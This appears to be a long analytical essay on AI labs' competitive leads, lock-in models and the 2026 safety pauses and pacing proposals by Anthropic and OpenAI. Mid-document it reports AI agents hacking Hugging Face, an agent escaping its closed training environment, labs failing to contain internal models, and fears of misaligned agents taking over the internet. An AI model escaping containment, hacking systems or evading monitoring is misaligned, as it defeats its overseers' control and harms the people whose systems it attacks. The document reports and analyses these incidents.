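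The low figures for Claude also worry people who want to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that a lab could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest probably took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

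If the most valuable methods stay secret, Kaplan's finding favors the leader instead. A rival with as many chips would get less from each one, and buying more might not close the gap. Labs evidently value this kind of secrecy, since they usually hide even how much computing power they use for training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that publishing its figures would hurt the company competitively. AI could make such secrets easier to keep, because a lab whose models do most of its research needs to share its methods with fewer people, so fewer people could take them to a competitor.

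## When a lead becomes nearly permanent

Secrecy slows a follower down, but a slow follower can still catch up if the leader stumbles. A lead becomes almost permanent only when being ahead helps the leader stay ahead. Lock-in occurs when this effect is so strong that rivals cannot close the gap by ordinary competition, such as hiring better researchers or cutting prices. Even temporary lock-in can matter, because a lab that nobody could challenge for ten years could settle many questions about how the world uses AI.

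### Controlling a market and overruling a state

Google has handled most of the world's web searches for two decades and still has to obey American courts. A frontier lab could similarly dominate the AI market without gaining power over any government.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a much stronger position, a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016). An actor could have this advantage and choose not to use it.

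The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines an economic counterpart. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI brings in income and experience that widen the lead faster than the follower can close it by copying and investing. Such a country might be unable to coerce anyone. Sytsma adds that the advantage need not be permanent, because conditions can change.

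Even an enormous economic lead may not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make a leak-proof missile defence possible. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion of nuclear deterrence, points out that no country can test a first strike on its real target, so its leaders could hardly be confident it would work. A strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's 1,000 warheads would still leave 50.

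### The same six months at different speeds

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability L months after the leader, and capability doubles every D months. The leader then has 2^(L ÷ D) times the follower's capability. The table applies this formula to a six-month lead.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
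| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), effective computing power in AI development, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 64-fold advantage equals about 22 months of growth. That would be a large gap between two commercial products, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to overpower a rival determined to resist.

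Growth may also speed up partway through a race. Suppose two labs each double their capability every three months, and one is six months ahead. Automated research then makes it possible to double every month. The outcome a year later depends on which labs reach that faster pace, and when.

| | Lead after a year | Ratio after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab speeds up | 6 months | 4 |
| Both speed up on the same day | 2 months | 4 |
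| Each speeds up when it reaches the leader's present level | 6 months | 64 |
| Only the leader ever speeds up | 30 months | 1,024 |

People often imagine recursive self-improvement as starting once a lab's AI is good enough at research. In that case the ratio jumps to 64, but the follower is still only six months behind, because it gets the same boost when its own AI reaches that level. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those six months to deprive the follower of something it needs, such as chips, or to stop it by law or force.

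If progress slows instead, the ratio shrinks again. At a hard limit, the leader would have to stop and the follower would catch up six months later, so even a 64-fold lead would last only six more months.

Leaks also affect how large a lead can grow. Suppose the leader is *x* doublings ahead, its own research adds *a* doublings to the lead each year, and copying closes the gap at a rate *k*. The lead then changes by *a* − *kx* doublings a year and settles at *a* ÷ *k*. If *a* is 2 and *k* is 0.5, the leader ends up four doublings ahead, or 16 times as capable. If *k* is 2, it ends up only one doubling ahead. The leader stays in first place in both cases, but its lead doesn't keep growing.

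If being ahead also makes research faster, a grows with the lead x instead of staying fixed. If a equals bx, the lead changes by (b − k)x a year, so it grows without limit when b is larger than k and shrinks toward zero when b is smaller. With k at 0.4, the lead grows by about 10% a year if b is 0.5 and shrinks by about 10% a year if b is 0.3. Fairly small changes in how much leaks out could therefore decide whether a lead lasts.

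### Whether gradual progress could still produce a winner

In a hard takeoff, an AI quickly improves far beyond human ability, and whoever controls it might gain a decisive strategic advantage almost at once. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that slower progress spread across many projects could also lead to such an advantage. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

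The argument is based on military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If change comes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. Technology projects sometimes have leads that long. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

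Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

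The review compares the competitors to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and they end up less than three seconds apart. Keeping a three-year lead during such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

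So a leader's prospects depend on how much of its progress comes from research that only it can use. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough.

Another objection is that the other projects could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, and that if it succeeded, it would be another project with a decisive advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead this way, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over a government through lobbying and activism, with its AI's help, and so wouldn't have to fight one.

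### How an overtaking lab might stay ahead

For a fast follower to turn a narrow lead into lock-in, several things would have to happen in order.

1. The leader slows down to make its AI safer.
2. The follower keeps going and passes it.
3. The new leader keeps its best models for its own use.
4. Those models speed up its research more than other labs' models speed up theirs.
5. The new leader turns its better technology into computing power, customers and political protection that its rivals can't match.

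If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a 3% chance, or 33% if each step had an 80% chance.

A leading lab can lose first place even if it doesn't slow down. Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI in early 2026, though OpenAI hadn't paused. A slowdown makes overtaking easier, but the old leader keeps its chips, staff and unreleased work, so it is better equipped than any other lab to follow the new leader closely. The new leader, meanwhile, has no one ahead to copy and has to make its own discoveries.

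Keeping the best models internal costs money. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought an AI project could fund itself with investors' money for about five years while keeping its discoveries to itself. Costs are much higher now, and Anthropic's cash and credit would last only about two years without revenue. But a lab can sell its previous model while using the newest one internally, and then it loses only the extra revenue the newest model would have earned. Labs therefore seem quite likely to keep their best models internal, at least for a few months at a time.

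### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether a lab's own models can speed up its research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

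The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because the benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

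Lock-in depends on how much more Anthropic speeds up than its rivals do. If only Anthropic had sped up, a rival moving at the old pace would fall behind by almost a year of its own progress every year. But researchers at OpenAI and Google probably get much of the same help from AI, because Anthropic sells most of its models and both companies have strong models of their own. If all the labs speed up together, leads measured in months get shorter.

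*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for their experiments, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The test was an early version and covered only one method, and labs have released stronger models since October.

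The two findings are compatible because METR measured people and AI working together, while Epoch AI tested AI working alone. Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI reduces five of them to almost nothing. The project then goes twice as fast, which is roughly Anthropic's position. If AI takes over eight of the ten months, the project goes five times as fast, but it can't go faster until AI can also do the remaining two months of inventing and judging. Epoch AI's test suggests that models released by October were poor at that part.

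Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimate what would happen after AI took over all of a lab's research. Their scenario starts when a lab can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that algorithms and other software would at first improve eight times as fast as in 2020 to 2024.

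Progress might then accelerate or slow down, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. In their model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here r compares how much research effort AI adds as it improves with how much harder new discoveries become, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The more researchers working in parallel get in each other's way or have to wait for computing power, the lower p is. If p is 0.5 and r is 1.2, their median, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the pace has almost doubled after ten doublings. If r is 0.7 instead, progress is more than four times slower after ten doublings.

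| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years | About 20% | About 10% |

A short lead could matter a great deal in this scenario. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, or about a 3.2-fold improvement a year. At eight times that pace, software would improve about 10,000-fold a year. If a lab reached full automation six months before its rival, its software would be 100 times as good as the rival's by the time the rival also reached full automation. At the earlier pace, a six-month lead would make it 1.8 times as good.

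Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the exact numbers. It holds the number of chips constant, which makes its estimates conservative. But it also assumes that the lab never pauses for people to understand the new systems or check that they are safe, so a leader that did pause would pull ahead more slowly than these figures imply. They also mention sceptics who doubt that such an explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If the sceptics are right, the leader's software advantage could never exceed a factor of ten, and a follower with the same chips would soon erase it.

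### Turning better models into lasting income

Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for the next models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) calls this a flywheel and reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's grew tenfold. So far the flywheel has been too weak to lock in a lead, since OpenAI had more revenue first and Anthropic still overtook it.

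Political protection might last longer. A leading lab can lobby for rules that only a large company can afford to follow, or persuade its government that its success is a matter of national security. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions help American labs against Chinese ones but do little to protect one American lab from another. A government that believed a lab was about to become unbeatable might also take control of it rather than protect it.

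Sytsma simulates how an economic lead might reinforce itself. The simulations follow a leading economy and a trailing one over 20 years, and track the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and the hardware available to run AI. Some runs also include a gap in other kinds of capital. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. Each of the 4,000 runs uses different random values for how strongly the gaps affect each other.

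In about half of the runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. The economies were converging in about a fifth of the runs, and this fraction hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start therefore made the leader's dominance more extreme without making it more likely.

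The leaders reached a hundredfold gap by three routes.

| Route | Runs |
|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up further AI progress | 1,942 |
| Income from AI pays for more hardware, which improves the AI | 80 |
| Wider use of AI produces lessons that improve it, which leads to wider use | 2 |

The last two routes can work even if rivals copy the technology quickly. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the effect of use on quality times the effect of quality on use exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's examples, both effects are 0.9 and both rates are 0.2, so the lead grows because 0.81 exceeds 0.04. Most economies on this path soon run short of hardware, and then reinvesting income becomes more important. In Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay with the same title as the report, the median time to reach the hundredfold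 gap is about 10 years when AI progress feeds itself, though a few cases take only three. Without that feedback, the median is about 14.5 years.

These shares should not be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on how strongly better AI is assumed to speed up AI progress, which the simulations do not test. Sytsma drew the strength of this feedback evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed from the start that a technology lead widens by itself. By a rough calculation, 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the others. The top of the range also depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after leaks and imitation.

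Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies to slow its research and its use of AI. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

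| Follower's response | AI progress feeds itself | AI progress doesn't feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When AI progress sped up further AI progress, strong denial worked more often if the follower began while the gap was still small, succeeding in about a quarter of cases.

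All this is about economies rather than companies. A lab can't impose export controls on a competitor, though it can ask a government to. American labs also hire from the same pool of researchers, rent chips from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers, so knowledge and money probably move between them much faster than between hostile countries. Sytsma's model also assumes that AI can replace any human worker and never escapes its owner's control. In the model, the fastest route to dominance takes three years, whereas the leading lab has changed within months.

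### Why copying might fail the second time

A lab that took the lead by copying knows exactly how it did so, but the lab it passed knew too and had the same defences against copying available. If the old leader didn't use them, it probably needed the revenue or didn't think the danger justified the cost. The new leader faces the same costs, so it needs some further advantage to keep its lead.

Faster research could make a lead harder to close. Suppose a follower always needs three months to copy a new method. If capability doubles every three months, then by the time the follower finishes, its copy is half as good as what the leader has. If capability doubles every month, the copy is an eighth as good. Methods still leak to the follower, but they are worth much less. Faster research favours a new leader only if the acceleration comes after it takes the lead, because an earlier acceleration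 would have protected the old leader in the same way.

The new leader may also be able to hide that it is ahead. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even in public models. Suppose the new leader is one month ahead, and capability doubles every month at full speed. If the old leader notices and returns to full speed, it stays one month behind, with half its rival's capability. If it doesn't notice and continues at half speed for six months, it falls four months behind, with a sixteenth of its rival's capability.

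Secrecy offers less protection against theft, and a bigger lead would make the new leader's weights more worth stealing. The old leader would also start from nearly the same methods and a similar number of chips. A new leader with only a better model would therefore probably stay ahead for months rather than decades. To stay ahead longer, it would have to use those months to gain control of something that a rival can't copy, most plausibly chips. That would be difficult for a lab that rents its chips from companies with AI models of their own.

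### How long a leader can afford to wait

A leader can use its lead to slow down and do safety work. If it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, a follower working at f times the leader's normal speed catches up after L ÷ (f − s) months. The table shows how long this takes for a six-month lead.

| Leader's speed during safety work | Follower at normal speed | Follower copying its way to 1.5 times normal speed |
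|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 months | 4 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 8 months |

Against a follower working at normal speed, the leader gives up the same six months of progress in every row. It can pause completely for six months or work slightly slower for two years. The slowdown is the worse choice if the follower gains by copying.

Today's leads give labs little time to pause. The two leading American labs may be only weeks apart, so either could pause alone for a few weeks at most without losing its place. If they paused together, they would have perhaps four months before open-weight models matched the ones they had already released, and longer if their unreleased models were much better. Even that is probably well short of the year or two of testing that Shulman thinks most lab leaders would want.

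It also matters when a leader uses its lead. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once a system exists, which is a reason to wait until then. But if the whole field speeds up in the meantime, a six-month lead could shrink to two months. That might be acceptable if AI sped up safety research as well, because the leader could then do six months of work in two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that a lab may not know when a lead has become nearly permanent. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

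A leading lab that believes a lead can become permanent will be less willing to use its own lead to pause. Suppose a lab estimates that it is six months ahead, but its real lead is equally likely to be three, six or nine months. A two-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, with no danger of being overtaken. A five-month pause would lower it to 6%, with a one-in-three chance of being overtaken. If the lab could soon win back first place, it might regard being overtaken as only a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe. The one-in-three chance of being overtaken would then be as bad as a 1.7% chance of catastrophe. That is less than the 2 percentage points of risk removed by the extra three months, so the lab would choose the longer pause. If it expected never to regain first place, and regarded that as half as bad as a catastrophe, the same chance of being overtaken would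 be as bad as a 17% chance of catastrophe, and it would choose the two-month pause.

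## What labs did when safety and position conflicted

A lab can give up little by promising to put safety first while no competitor is close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to face competition by the time safety required larger sacrifices, and each wrote conditions about its rivals into its commitments.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would judge the rival's values and prospects and work out the details case by case. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it focuses on safety and led for part of 2026, but OpenAI still competes with it.

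The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But, as index.vn reported, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company doesn't deploy a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities until it has reduced the risks enough. Models with even more dangerous abilities need safeguards during development too. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

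Critics objected to the clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025). The clause's weak point is that it relies on a judgement about overall risk. Once a rival's dangerous system is available, a second one may seem to add little risk, so a lab that wants to relax its safeguards can easily convince itself that the clause allows it. Grace's argument discounts risk for rivals in the same way, and that discount is sound only if the second system's danger replaces the first's instead of adding to it.

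In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic unilaterally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

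Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

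The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry matters most for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met when the pace of progress has doubled, or is expected to, plausibly in large part because of automated research. The company plans measures such as ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, alignment tests and published risk reports. It recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong case that even the best-resourced governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. In an amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

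Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. Like the discount for rivals, this argument is strong only if the danger depends on the most reckless lab, as in Polborn's model.

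OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic's conditional commitments apply only if its rivals are careful. In both cases, the least careful developer influences everyone else's precautions, and a lab can cite that developer as a reason to do less.

### Calls for restraint, June to September

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier development. The company warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs joined the calls for better coordination on the pace of development.

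OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

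On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face hack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

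Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two, if labs used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
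2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. That step also makes the second more feasible because, as Fudenberg and Koh showed, rivals can hold each other to a slower pace only if they can detect cheating.

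Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk responded favourably within days to the call for a slowdown in new AI developments. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction among the heads of the largest AI companies. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reported that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. But he also warned against concentrating AI in a few hands. Later that month, he asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards.

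On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment. The pause lasted until October 1.

The White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Amodei says it encourages steps across the industry similar to his plan for outside evaluators, but Gan noted that it sets no limit on speed.

### Models too dangerous to release

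On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both labs had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

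Employees were also discussing whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Outsiders would find such a decision hard to interpret, because it would protect the public from misuse but also keep the best model away from followers who could use it to build a better one. A lab could make this choice to secure its lead or because it feared its own model, and the difference would be whether it also stopped using the model for its own research.

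### The proposals of November 30

Six days later, Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlined a law on frontier AI with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside the labs
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a requirement to pace the frontier

The law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

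Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models.

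Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Press accounts of the announcement differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which customers would notice much sooner than a delay in training.

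On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, a way to check whether labs obeyed it, or a penalty for breaking it.

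The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a yardstick called perplexity and published the company's scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower score is better.

On December 4, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but objected that perplexity doesn't reflect anything a model learns during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

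Labs could also game the measure by training a model so that its perplexity looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Finally, a limit would push labs to do more of the later training, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

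Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, abilities improved 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave similarly, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because labs would probably put more effort into later training once the cap stopped them from improving the earlier stage.

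Kaplan's objections don't look like an attempt to protect Anthropic's own freedom. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet became more capable while their perplexity stayed almost the same, so a cap on perplexity alone might have done little to slow that progress. The extra measures Kaplan wants would have detected it.

### What each step cost

| Step | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning |
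| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training and testing its most capable models |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks of the first training stage, plus the work of more than 100 staff |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Probably a few days of progress per model at present |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Some secrecy and control |
| Published perplexity scores (both labs) | Some secrecy |
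| Calls for laws and common limits | Nothing until governments or rivals act on them |

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Amodei made a similar claim about Anthropic's delay. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

The true cost is probably lower. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, although it has reassigned some of the staff who do that work. It can also use the spare chips to serve customers, which would be valuable because it has been renting extra computing power at short notice. Investors showed no alarm, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

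The 14-day wait sets the lab back even less. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does as much as it would in 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the lab loses a week. The wait therefore delays the lab most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is also when checking a new model is most valuable. Whether Anthropic keeps the rule under those conditions will be better evidence of its priorities than its willingness to try the rule now.

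Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors its position more clearly. Publishing them was a real sacrifice for a lab that guards its secrets, and OpenAI did so before Anthropic published its own scores.

All these sacrifices are small compared with what Amodei says is necessary. In September he wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that.

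### Fear held back by competition

One explanation of this record is that lab leaders are sincerely afraid but can't do much alone. If so, they would take modest steps by themselves, refuse to promise larger ones unless rivals joined in, and ask for a common rule. Anthropic has done all of this. OpenAI's record fits too, although it stopped its training only after its own agents had escaped its control, and any company might have stopped then to fix the fault.

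A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a test of this explanation, which is that labs that wanted collective restraint would lobby for it. Both companies now do so publicly. Amodei complained about how slowly politics moves in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In his November outline, he opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to ask for either.

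But a company risks little by asking for a law that may not pass. Supporting a particular bill that would soon slow the company down would be more convincing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei also asks for three specific bills in his essay, which he presents as ways to restrain China. They concern access to advanced chips, so they would mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI's proposal is harder to credit as lobbying for restraint because it doesn't yet name a limit, so nobody can tell how much it would restrain OpenAI.

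Both labs therefore pass the thread's version of the test, Anthropic more clearly. Neither has yet passed the harder version, which requires a lab to use its influence to get a rule that would immediately hurt its own interests.

### Protection of an existing lead

Critics suspect that the leading labs want to stop the race while they are winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and argues that the right response to Amodei's writing is to stop entrusting him with so much power.

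A shared limit on the speed of AI development could benefit the leading lab by preserving its lead. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The endorsements are harder to explain as attempts to protect a lead, because Musk's lab was not ahead, and neither was OpenAI when Altman first responded. Their support suggests that they didn't expect Amodei's plan to lock them out. It doesn't prove that they were sincere, since a lab that is behind might welcome a slowdown because it expects to catch up. Protecting a lead also doesn't explain why Anthropic would slow down alone, since that shrinks its lead.

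Chinese commentators see the American labs' campaign as strategic. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's pause initiative as part of a longer effort. According to the analysis, the company had prepared for it with red lines on military work, repeated reports on security threats and a research institute to support its policy advocacy, but was disappointed by the reception. Tian Feng's complaint about kicking away the ladder, made in the dispute over distillation, could apply here too. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold Chinese labs back, which could look to Beijing like a request to accept second place permanently.

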